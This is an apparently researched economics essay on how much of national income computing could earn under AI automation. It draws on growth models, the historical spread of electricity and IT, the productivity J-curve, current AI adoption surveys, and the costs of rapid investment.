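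Suppose that people run the power stations and that replacing one operator would take ten units of compute. As the rest of the economy grows, electricity becomes scarcer and operators' wages rise. Eventually an operator costs more than the ten units could earn elsewhere, and the power company switches to compute. The same happens to every bottleneck. But a potter's wage may level off below the cost of the compute needed to replace the potter, in which case people keep making pots.

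Once computers do some of all the bottleneck work, a worker is worth exactly the compute that he or she saves. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, output becomes

*output = A × (compute + compute-equivalent of all workers)*

where A is the output that one unit of compute adds. The compute-equivalent of a worker is what it would take to replace that worker in the most computationally demanding task he or she can do. If that is ten units and each unit adds $5,000 of output a year, the worker earns $50,000. When the economy has a thousand times as much compute, the worker still earns $50,000.

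Output therefore grows at the same rate as compute in the long run, while total wages stop growing. Labour's share of income is its part of the sum in brackets. If workers are equivalent to 100 units of compute and computers provide another 100, each earns half. With 10,000 units from computers, labour earns about 1%, and its share approaches zero as compute grows. Supplementary work doesn't change this, because workers who do it earn less than the compute that would replace them.

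Workers earn more in total than they did before AGI. Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below their earlier level because a small group could set up a zone without AGI and produce what it did before. This no longer holds if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because the zone would have to bid for it against the AGI economy.

If computers also do research, output grows faster than compute. Jones and Tonetti assume that doubling the stock of ideas makes further progress eight times as hard. Under that assumption, output grows a third faster than compute, so 30% growth in compute gives 40% growth in output. Growth still doesn't explode, because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a constant rate. He doesn't model the cost of producing more compute.

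### How far away the limit is

The result that compute eventually earns all the income does not specify when this would happen. Rough numbers help show how much compute it would take to get close. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia AI chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so these chips would then add only about 0.3% to the workforce.

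In Restrepo's formula, compute earns at least half of income once there is enough of it to do the work of all human workers. That would take about 350 times as many chips. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace the increase would take seven years. It would take about fifteen years if a brain's work requires 10^18 operations a second, the top of Restrepo's range, instead of the 10^15 behind Trammell and Korinek's figure. Both estimates assume that the software exists by then and that chip production keeps up this pace, so they are closer to lower bounds than to forecasts.

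Restrepo's account of the transition matters more for whether computing's share could rise *quickly*. If compute is scarce, firms know how to automate a task before they have enough compute to do it, so they automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least. The value of a unit of compute falls smoothly, and total wages rise towards their limit.

If missing algorithms are what limits automation, the transition happens in jumps. Compute is plentiful and relatively cheap, and firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how. The value of compute can then jump because a large stock of computers has a valuable new use. Computing's share of income could stay low for years and rise abruptly after a software breakthrough, without unusual growth in the number of chips. The real transition could combine both patterns, as Restrepo says, and the model does not determine which one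 dominates.

### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Computers take over harder tasks as technology improves. The outcome depends mainly on whether the difficulty of human tasks has an upper limit. If it does, computers eventually do everything. If it doesn't, some work always remains for people, and wages can rise forever as long as enough of that work is very hard.

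Labour can stop being scarce well before machines can do every task. As automation proceeds, capital spreads over more tasks and workers crowd into fewer. Suppose one machine is the amount of capital that does one worker's job. Once each remaining human task has as many workers as each automated task has machines, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. With ten machines per worker, this happens when machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%. This threshold is the same however low σ is.

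But σ determines how abruptly the economy gets there. The table assumes ten times as much capital as labour and uses the equation for machine income from Aghion and colleagues, which also applies to this model.

| Tasks that machines can do | Capital's share, σ = 0.5 | Capital's share, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 9% |
| 83% | 70% | 22% |
| 91% | 91% | 91% |

With σ at 0.2, capital's share rises tenfold while machines take over only another 11% of all tasks. In Korinek and Suh's own illustration of this case, wages rise ever faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and then fall by about 85%. So the weak links that hold capital's share down for a long time also make it rise more steeply at the end. The model doesn't separate computers from other capital, but it shows that a low share doesn't prove a high one is far off.

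They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2% a year and wages keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Much faster growth; wages collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Roughly ten times the usual growth; wages collapse sooner |
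| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Wages collapse, then recover as capital catches up |

The 5 and 20 years come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made in May 2023. They are inputs to the simulations, so the scenarios show what would follow if AGI arrived on a given date, but are not evidence about when it will arrive.

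In the last scenario, labour becomes scarce again once people have built enough machines for the automated tasks. Capital's share would then presumably fall back. A rapid rise in computing's share could therefore be temporary if automation stopped short of the hardest tasks.

### Reinvesting output in AI workers

The models so far leave open how fast an economy could build the machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the argument that it could build them very fast. Today an economy can use its output to buy more factories, but not more workers. If AI can do people's jobs, the economy can also buy more AI workers. The added factories and AI workers produce more output, part of which pays for still more of them.

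How fast this loop runs depends on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that running one would cost about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices, if the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second and AI software is equally efficient. Output would then grow more than 30% a year, even without technological improvement, if people saved and invested at least 20% of it. Western countries have often saved that much.

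The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000, and by the same formula people would have to invest their entire output. Chip prices relative to performance were halving about every 2.5 years, so the cost would take about eight years to fall back to $15,000. The required saving rate doubles to 40% if AI workers and other capital lose 30% of their value each year. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out the cost of robots and the effect of soaring demand on chip prices, both of which would slow the loop.

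Growth can accelerate if some of the output also pays for research. Under the preferred estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, this happens as long as doubling all machines and AI workers raises output by at least 60%. Standard growth theory suggests that doubling every physical input would double output, so growth could still accelerate if scarce resources reduced that gain somewhat.

All of this requires AI that can flexibly replace people in most jobs at a modest cost, and the argument doesn't show when such AI will exist. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not, but they are inconsistent about what those odds cover. Their introduction gives even odds that widespread automation and the resulting growth will both happen, while their discussion gives even odds of explosive growth if near-complete automation happens. The two estimates agree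 only if such automation is almost certain this century.

### Computers or other machines?

Three of these models separate computing from other inputs clearly enough to show how income is divided after full automation. The income shares in Erdil and Besiroglu's model follow from its equation for output if each input earns what it adds to output.

| Model | Computing | Other capital | Human labour | Unassigned |
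|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | At least 27% | At least 50% | Near zero | Up to 23% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 70% | 30% | Near zero | None |
| Restrepo | Near 100% | Not in the model | Near zero | None |

The differences come mostly from how each model treats buildings, vehicles and machines, so we can learn little about AI from them. Hanson counts education as other capital, so the labour that computers can replace earns only 25% of income, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu put labour's share at 70%. Restrepo's model has no other capital. He suggests treating compute as a bundle of computers and energy for physical work, and he assumes that computers can control whatever machinery they need. It makes sense that compute earns all the income in his model if a robot's motors and the power station that supplies it count as compute.

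Computing's share of income excludes motors and power stations, so it would be lower than Restrepo's limit. It could still be many times today's 3%.

Korinek and Suh raise the possibility that compute earns very high returns at first and then, after an adjustment that may be long, earns the same return as other capital. That would end the premium that scarce chips earn, but computing's share could still be large. Income depends on the size of the stock as well as the return on each dollar, so if most capital consisted of computers, they would earn most of capital's income even at an ordinary return.

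A more serious problem is that computing's share could fall if compute becomes too cheap relative to the equipment it works with. After full automation, σ between computers and workers is high, so cheaper compute no longer shifts income to labour. But a warehouse run by AI still needs shelves, motors and a roof, and more computation is a poor substitute for them. Suppose computing earns 50% of income, σ between computing and other capital is 0.5, and the relative price of computing falls 30% a year. Computing's share would drop to 14% within ten years, and the income it lost would go to the owners of other capital, such as warehouses and robots.

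Hanson's model excludes this by setting σ at one, and Restrepo's by leaving out capital other than compute. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute levels off because each unit can always replace the same amount of every kind of work. That is only plausible if the supply of physical equipment grows along with compute. AI could also make robots and buildings cheaper to build, so their prices might fall too, and nobody has good evidence on whether they would fall faster than the price of compute.

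### Scarce land, energy and materials

Once machines have replaced workers, income could go to whatever is still scarce instead of to computing. Trammell and Korinek show that if production needs a fixed resource for which machines are a poor substitute, growth eventually stops and the resource's share of income rises to 100%. Owners of land or mines would then receive the income that goes to owners of compute in Restrepo's model.

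They consider this unlikely for the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income now, and their share isn't clearly rising. If their share stayed at 5% and machines completely replaced labour, capital's share would rise from about 33% to 95%, and long-run growth would increase more than tenfold.

That forecast rests on σ being one between resources and everything else. If it is lower, the resource share rises. Suppose resources earn 5%, their supply is fixed, and the quantity of all other inputs grows a hundredfold:

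| σ between resources and other inputs | Resources' share of income |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 84% |

But supply isn't fixed over a range like this. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that people have built on only about 1.5% of habitable land. Trammell and Korinek add that the rare-earth metals used in electronics are found in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so people could mine far more of them with enough energy. These physical limits seem too remote to prevent a growth explosion from starting.

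Bottlenecks are much more likely in the short run. Studies of energy use often find that σ is well below one over short periods and higher over longer ones, because people need time to replace equipment and build new supply. In a takeoff lasting a few years, the owners of existing power stations and grid connections could earn a large share of the income that would go to computing in a slower transition. Erdil and Besiroglu note that bottlenecks have not often blocked faster growth. From a crude extrapolation of history, they estimate a 40% chance that a bottleneck appears before growth accelerates tenfold, but they think the true chance is substantially lower.

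### Paying for human service

People may also keep paying for work because a person does it. Chess programs have played better than any human for years, but audiences still watch people play. Trammell and Korinek report that Korinek expects similar demand to survive in areas such as childcare, sport and religious services.

Hanson found that his results hardly change if services that only people can provide still account for 5% of income. Growth after the transition is then about 31% a year instead of 45%, and wages rise along with the economy. Computing's minimum share falls from 27% to 22%.

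The 5% stays constant because σ is one in his model. With a lower σ, Baumol's cost disease would push it up. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a pessimistic case in which people insist on a human for a quarter of all tasks and σ is one-third. Output still rises eightfold, which would count as explosive growth if it happened within several years. They conclude that a preference for human service is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

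The quarter of tasks that people do could easily keep computing's share low, though. In that same case, as machine-made goods become almost free, nearly all spending goes to those tasks, and computing's share falls toward zero.

Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human for long. Few parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch, and he thinks enough compute could make up for what a machine therapist lacks. This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but less so for a wedding or a football match, where the audience pays mostly for the people taking part. Even there, demand may have a limit, because households have only so many hours for weddings and football. If they stop wanting more, these services become supplementary work in Restrepo's sense, and their share of income shrinks as the economy grows.

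## How long earlier technologies and IT took to spread

Most of the growth models above assume that firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply, but firms have often taken decades. A new machine may not be profitable until they have redesigned the work, trained people and replaced the buildings or equipment that suited the old machine. However good the technology is, the time these changes take limits how fast automation can raise computing's share of income.

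### Electric motors in American factories

The standard example is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David compared with computing in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He describes the United States in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Engineers already expected electricity to transform factories, shops and homes, but only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

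Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains what factories had to change. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to them. Factories moved away from this system in three steps:

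1. From the 1880s, some replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. From the mid-to-late 1890s, factories began to arrange machines in groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They no longer had to turn every shaft in the building to run a few machines.
3. In the 1920s, many gave each machine its own motor. With no heavy shafts overhead, they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and place machines in the order in which materials passed through them.

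The third step brought the largest gains, but it worked best in a new building. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the slow progress before the 1920s mainly to old factories that were still too useful to replace. Factories also needed cheap power from outside. In 1909, 64% of motor capacity ran on electricity that factories generated themselves, but in 1929 the same share ran on electricity they bought (Atack and Bateman, *Power in manufacturing*).

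The table divides Atack and Bateman's figures for motor capacity by Devine's totals for factory power. The productivity columns rescale Devine's indexes so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Motors' share of factory power | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 87 | 111 |
| 1899 | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

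If we interpolate between these dates, motors went from 3% to 30% of factory power in about 14 years, from roughly 1897 to 1911. This is the same tenfold rise considered in earlier sections for computing's share of income, and even this successful technology took more than a decade to achieve it. The rise was also easier to achieve for motors, because a share of horsepower in one sector can rise much faster than a share of the whole economy's income.

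Productivity gains came much later. By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of factory power, but output per hour had risen only 28% in twenty years and output per unit of capital had fallen. Output per hour rose 72% over the next decade.

David and Wright find that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s, which suggests a common cause. They credit both electricity and the rising price of labour. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly pay in industry was 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade before, which gave firms a strong reason to use labour better. Without that pressure, the gains from electricity might have taken even longer to appear. TFP rose 76% in manufacturing over the decade but 22% in the private economy as a whole, or about 2% a year, which was excellent but nowhere near explosive growth.

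### Electricity compared with IT

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compare the spread of electricity with that of IT. They date the start of each technology's spread from when it reached 1% of horsepower (for electricity) or 1% of the capital stock (for IT) in the median industry.

| | Electricity | IT |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1894 | 1971 |
| Adoption stops accelerating | About 1905 | About 1997 |
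| Adoption levels off | About 1929 | Not by 2003 |
| Fall in price relative to consumer prices | About 10-fold | About 10,000-fold |
| Spread across industries | Fairly even | Uneven |

IT took more than twice as long as electricity to reach the point where adoption stopped accelerating, even though its price fell far more. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the rapid fall in price may have caused some of the delay. In the rental-cost formula, an expected fall in price adds to the cost of owning a computer, so a firm that doesn't urgently need one is better off waiting. Jovanovic and Rousseau also think that learning to use a computer was a bigger obstacle for households than learning to use electricity, since households mainly had to wait for electricity to reach their street.

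The comparison is somewhat biased against IT, because motors' share is measured against other sources of power only, while computers' share is measured against all capital, including buildings and trucks. Jovanovic and Rousseau measure IT capital at constant 1996 prices, which exaggerates the growth of its share, so the acceleration up to 1997 may be partly an artefact. Their household figures are easier to compare. Nearly 70% of homes had electricity by 1929, 35 years after electricity's starting date, and personal computers were spreading among households about as quickly.

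They concluded that IT's full impact was still to come and expected faster growth in the first half of this century than in the 1950s and 1960s. Instead, American productivity growth slowed at about the time they wrote, as an earlier section described. The forecast could still come true, but the history of electricity was little help in predicting when computing would raise productivity growth.

### Adoption lags across countries

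Two technologies are a small sample. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) study 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and find that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. Many countries have no record of when they first adopted a technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from how steeply its use grew. Use tends to grow steeply when a technology is new to a country and more slowly later, so steep growth suggests recent adoption.

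The next table uses estimates from a draft by Comin and Hobijn (2008), in which the overall average lag was 47 years. The American lags are calculated from how far the United States was ahead of the average.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | US lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 |
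| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 10 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 |

Adoption lags have shortened a great deal, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn find nearly the same trend before and after 1950, but note that it can't continue forever. Starting from the internet's eight years, the lag would have reached zero for technologies invented in about 2002, so we can't learn much about AI from the trend.

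It probably also overstates how much adoption has sped up. The data end in 2003, so they could not include a lag of more than 20 years for the internet, and countries that had not yet adopted it are missing from the average. The draft also discards almost a third of its estimates as implausible because they put adoption more than ten years before the invention. Still, the difference between 118 years and 8 is too large for these problems to explain fully.

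A technology can arrive after a short lag and still not be used much. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates the lag and the intensity of use separately for 25 technologies and gets a similar average lag of 42 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extends this approach to 31 technologies and finds that developing economies use them only about half as intensively as advanced ones.

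Computing's share of the economy depends more on the amount of use than on the number of users. The number of users tends to follow an S-curve that flattens when almost everyone has the technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that this pattern does not hold when the measure also includes how much each adopter uses the technology. An accountant who asks a chatbot one question a week and one who keeps several AI agents running all day both count as users, though the second may need thousands of times as much computing.

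### The productivity J-curve

When a firm reorganises, its measured productivity often falls before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. It buys $50,000 of AI software and takes five employees off their normal work for a year to redesign how the firm operates. Sales fall to $9.5 million, so output per employee falls 5%. The redesign is valuable, but statisticians do not record it as output. The next year all 100 employees serve customers again and sales reach $11 million. Measured productivity rises 16%, but part of that gain is a return on the previous year's unrecorded investment.

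For a whole economy, the error is approximately

*error in productivity growth = income share of unrecorded capital × its growth − unrecorded investment as a share of output × its growth*

Suppose unrecorded investment equals 2% of output and grows 50% a year, while the capital it has built up earns 1% of income and grows 30% a year. Official productivity growth is then 0.7 percentage points too low. If that investment later stops growing, and the capital earns 3% of income and grows 10% a year, official productivity growth is 0.3 points too high.

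The reorganisation in this example cost ten times as much as the software. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), an article in the Richmond Fed's magazine, reports Brynjolfsson's estimate that, based on past experience, firms are likely to make $9 or $10 of such intangible investments for every $1 they spend on tangible technology. That ratio can't hold in each year of the current boom. Wells expects the big technology companies to spend at least $650 billion on AI in 2026, and nine times that is close to a fifth of US GDP. If the ratio is right, users of AI would need many years to make the matching intangible investments.

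If firms must put $9 into reorganisation for every $1 they spend on computing, and both earn similar returns, only a tenth of the extra income goes to computing and the rest goes to firms' organisational capital. AI could then transform the economy while raising computing's share of income only modestly.

The J-curve is hard to test while a technology is still spreading, because productivity growth could be weak either because firms are still learning to use a valuable technology or because the technology is disappointing. Brynjolfsson thinks the gains from AI may be starting. In February 2026 he estimated that US productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. The official figure published in March was 2.2%, which is still above that average. But productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, and AI is only one possible cause of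 the increase.

### How fast AI is spreading

Surveys of individuals suggest that AI has spread unusually fast. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 55% of Americans reported using it in August 2025. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have used this survey to compare AI with earlier technologies. Wells reports that personal computers and the internet spread more slowly at comparable stages.

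That comparison depends on the starting date. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 makes AI's spread look extremely fast, but Comin and Hobijn count from invention, which for personal computers was years before most people could buy one. AI also had an easier start because most people could try a chatbot for free on a phone they already had, while the first buyers of personal computers had to pay for a machine.

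Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Wells cites a Stanford report that 78% of businesses used it in 2024, up from 55% a year earlier, and a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which just under 70% said their firms used it. The Census Bureau's figures for US firms are much lower, at about 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026 on the same question. The gap is probably mostly due to differences in who answers and what counts as use. The Census Bureau gives every firm the same weight regardless of size, and most firms are small.

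The Census figures are the most useful for measuring speed because the survey question stayed the same. If adoption keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of US firms will use AI by early 2031. If it follows an S-curve instead, with the ratio of users to non-users growing at its recent rate, half will use it by about the end of 2029 and 80% by 2033. Motors took about 20 years to go from 25% to 78% of factory power, so on this measure AI is spreading roughly three times as fast. But two rounded survey figures are a weak basis for extrapolation, and the comparison favours AI because the measures differ. A factory with one motor among a hundred steam-driven machines would count as an adopter in a survey like the Census Bureau's, but would hardly raise motors' share of power.

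The reported effects of AI suggest that most firms are still at an early stage of using it. In the executive survey, 89% of firms reported no effect on productivity and more than 90% reported none on employment. A separate survey of finance chiefs by two regional Federal Reserve banks and Duke University found little or no productivity gain during 2025, and about two-thirds of firms expected at most a modest one the following year. Executives may miss small gains, and employees who finish early may not tell them. But executives would probably have noticed some effect if their firms had rebuilt production around AI.

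A few firms may be further along. The payments company Block laid off 4,000 workers in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that a much smaller team with AI tools could do more. Hosseini and Lichtinger, two Harvard researchers whose work Wells summarises, studied 285,000 American firms and found that junior employment fell sharply after firms adopted AI, mostly because those firms hired fewer people. These changes look like the beginning of reorganisation, although firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

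### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Unlike earlier technologies such as the electric motor, AI can help firms adopt it. It can write software, draft training materials and explain to new users how it works. If earlier technologies spread slowly because complementary work, such as redesigning factories and training workers, took firms a long time, AI might spread faster by doing some of that work.

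The evidence is strongest for learning. Jovanovic and Rousseau thought that the effort of learning to use home computers was the main barrier to their spread, and AI reduces that effort by accepting instructions in plain language. In an experiment that Wells describes, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated people writing tasks from their own occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those who had it took 40% less time, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. They were twice as likely as the others to be using ChatGPT in their jobs two weeks later, and 1.6 times as likely after two months. So people can benefit from AI and keep using it without much training. But the tasks were short enough for one person to do alone, and nobody had to change how a company worked.

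AI might also do much of the reorganising itself. Suppose a firm takes six years to adopt a technology fully, spending three on technical work, such as connecting old databases, and three on negotiating with staff, satisfying regulators and waiting for contracts to expire. If AI makes the technical work ten times as fast, the total falls from 6 years to 3.3. Making that work infinitely fast would save only another 0.3 years. The steps that AI doesn't speed up are weak links in adoption, and Conversable Economist also lists organisational and political change among the possible limits on AI's effect on growth.

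A more ambitious version of the argument is that firms won't need to reorganise. If an AI system can do everything a remote employee does, a firm can give it an email account and a manager, much as it would a new hire. The first factory motors also directly replaced steam engines, and they spread without new buildings but brought little gain. They saved mainly on fuel and convenience, whereas an AI system that replaced an employee would save a salary. With savings that large, firms could benefit considerably before they redesigned anything. It is unclear how soon AI will be reliable enough for this in most office jobs, and work that requires a body would still be left out.

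New firms offer another way around slow reorganisation, because they have no old factory or payroll system to protect. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that unusually large numbers of new companies joined the stock market during both the electrical and the IT eras. But they found no statistically significant tendency for industries with more new listings to adopt either technology more heavily. This is a weak test, because the electrical data cover only 15 industries. New firms also need time to win customers, and in fields such as banking and medicine they need licences too.

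So far the surveys are mostly evidence against the idea that AI has already removed the delay. Most firms reported no effect on productivity after about three years of access to capable chatbots, which would be hard to explain if AI had made reorganisation quick and easy. The surveys provide less evidence about AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision and were new to most firms when the executives answered. If agents shorten the delay, the Census figures should begin to rise faster and more firms should report productivity gains, rather than just more use.

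## How fast spending on computing can be raised

Even if every firm were ready to use AI tomorrow, suppliers would need time to provide the computing. Chip makers need new factories and trained engineers, and data centres need buildings and power connections. Buyers who want computing sooner have to pay more, and economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost. For example, doubling the stock of computers in one year costs more than doubling it over five.

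### What speed costs

Epoch AI puts numbers on this in a growth model called GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. The technical paper, *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), has a formula for the cost of new computing, which one can rearrange as

*actual cost ÷ base price = ((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × g)*

Here g is the computing added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The timescale a is roughly how many years suppliers need to expand without strain, and χ sets how steeply costs climb when buyers rush suppliers. The defaults are two years for a and 4 for χ. The table ignores worn-out chips, and its outer columns use the ends of Epoch AI's ranges for a and χ.

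| Computing added in a year | Mildest costs | Default | Steepest costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the stock (doubles it in five years) | 1.2 times base price | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 3.8 times | 24 times |
| 100% (doubles it in one year) | 2.3 times | 10 times | 156 times |

The default timescale comes from a study of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. The value of χ is closer to a guess. Epoch AI uses the equivalent of χ = 2 for ordinary capital, and reasoned that the supply chain for AI chips must be harder to expand.

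The default may be too steep. If chips double every ten months, the pace given earlier for Nvidia's AI chips, and replacements for worn-out chips are counted, the formula puts the cost at more than ten times the base price. But the base price, about $40,000, is what buyers paid for a leading Nvidia chip during this expansion. Some of that was presumably a premium for scarcity, since chip makers can charge more when they can't meet demand, but hardly the nine-tenths or more that the formula implies.

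### From investment to output and back

GATE simulates the world economy as a loop:

1. **Investment buys effective compute.** Spending on hardware adds chips, about 30% of which wear out each year. Research on hardware makes new chips better, while research on software gets more out of every chip, including the old ones.
2. **Training automates tasks.** Developers use part of the effective compute to train AI systems. In the default settings, machines begin to take over new tasks once training uses some 60,000 times as much effective compute as the largest run at the start of 2025. After that, each tenfold increase automates about another sixth of the remaining tasks, until machines can do everything. Letting a system run for longer on a problem can substitute for up to about a 300-fold increase in training.
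3. **The rest runs digital workers.** Their number is the compute available for a task divided by the compute needed to match one person at it. The hardest tasks need a billion times as much as the easiest.
4. **People and digital workers produce output.** They work with ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. σ between tasks is about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do hold output back.
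5. **Output pays for more investment.** More output leaves more to spend on chips and research, which starts the loop again.

In the model, a planner divides each year's output between consumption and each kind of investment. The planner maximises the welfare of a typical household over time and, by default, knows in advance how much compute full automation will take. The model has no competing companies, share prices or lenders.

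GATE also has no explicit limits on chip factories or electricity supply, so its adjustment costs have to stand in for both. Epoch AI hopes to add these limits later. The model's only physical ceiling on computing comes from the heat that chips give off, and that ceiling is about twenty billion times the starting stock.

### A quarter of world output

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the GATE model's default run puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), three months earlier, gave a figure of 20% and called it unrealistic. Investment in computing alone may pass 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level at the time. Most of this spending comes before AI earns much, because the model's planner invests to prepare for later automation.

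Epoch AI's model has two optional settings that make investment less aggressive. The first reduces the effect of research spending, because competitors get some of the benefit when a company discovers a better algorithm. When Potlogea and Ho divided that effect by ten, AI investment in 2025 hardly changed. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. Potlogea and Ho gave automation a 50% chance of stopping at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance of reaching all of them. With both settings on, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%.

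In this version, the planner learns only by seeing automation pass a level that the planner thought might be its ceiling. Epoch AI explains in the model's documentation that the most optimistic possibility the planner considers always turns out to be true. The 15% is a sensible estimate of how much someone with these doubts would invest at first, but the later path therefore shows only what happens if the most optimistic possibility is correct.

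Adjustment costs mainly affect how much computing the money buys. With GATE's starting values, $200 billion a year increases the stock of computing by about 130%. If the planner spent the whole $25 trillion on hardware, it would spend 125 times as much but add only about four times as much computing. When computing is being added that fast, doubling the amount added multiplies the cost by nearly 16. The multiple would be about 8 with χ at 3 and about 32 with χ at 5. Since nobody knows the true value of χ, the best level of investment is very uncertain even if everything else in the model is right.

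This also shows why spending is a poor measure of how much computing is added during a rush. Computing's share of investment could rise enormously even if most of the extra money went toward faster delivery rather than more computing.

### Are investors too cautious?

The five largest American technology investors plan to spend $755 billion worldwide in 2026, which is less than 1% of world output. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If spending $25 trillion brought full automation forward by one year, the wages that AI replaced could be worth twice the cost. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between current spending and sums of this size as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they add that one must weigh this against the harm AI might do.

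Private investors have good reasons to value that prize less than the planner does. Competition would pass much of the gain to customers. Potlogea and Ho mention that governments might tax or regulate what remained. They also mention psychological explanations, such as a habit of assuming that things will stay normal, but they can't say which reason matters most.

The model's assumptions probably explain more of the gap than timidity does. GATE assumes that AI software can replace people in every task without robots or other extra equipment, so its planner expects a return from chips alone that an investor would expect only from chips plus a great deal of machinery. Assuming only a 50% chance of full automation, together with the research setting, also cut investment by more than a third, and most investors would still consider those odds very optimistic. Investing 24% of world output would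 take nearly all of the world's savings, which GATE's technical paper puts at about 27% of output, leaving almost no money to replace roads, houses and power stations.

In the default run, the world economy also grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. If that forecast fails, it will be only weak evidence against GATE's technical assumptions, because nobody made the investment that was supposed to cause the growth. But if investors believed those assumptions, some would surely be spending far more.

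Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer what companies expect from what they spend. In their model, firms build data centres until one more would earn no extra profit, so a jump in investment shows how much they expect productivity to rise. The investment expected by 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. In the central case, as summarised in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, this increases the sector from roughly 3% of GDP to 8% by 2030.

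Two more jumps of the same size would raise the sector's share of the economy to 39%. Wachter and Wachter give each jump a 50% chance, so the chance of both is one in four. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so the odds are an assumption. These shares count all of the sector's output, including the part paid as wages, so the owners of computers would earn a smaller share.

The calculation assumes that companies are right about their prospects. Windfall Trust points out that they may be overbuilding, perhaps because each hopes to win a market with room for only one winner. In that case, the true productivity gain is smaller. Still, companies seem to be spending as if they expect something much bigger than an ordinary software boom and much smaller than GATE's full automation.

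### Earlier investment booms

Past booms show how quickly societies have moved money into a new technology. British railway investment rose from roughly 1% of GDP in 1844 to about 7% in 1847, then fell sharply as shareholders struggled to pay the instalments they had promised. American railways expanded in several waves between the 1850s and the 1880s, so that boom has no single start or peak, but investment was probably a few percent of GDP in the heaviest years. The American telecoms boom took about five years to peak, around 2000. Wachter and Wachter put that peak at about 1.5% of GDP, which AI investment has already passed.

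The fastest shift came in wartime, when American military spending went from around 2% of GDP in 1940 to around 40% in 1944. The government stopped civilian car production, rationed materials and paid for many of the factories itself. It could also draw on millions of people still out of work after the Depression. So an economy can move a third of its output to a new purpose within four years, but this took a government that could override what consumers and investors wanted.

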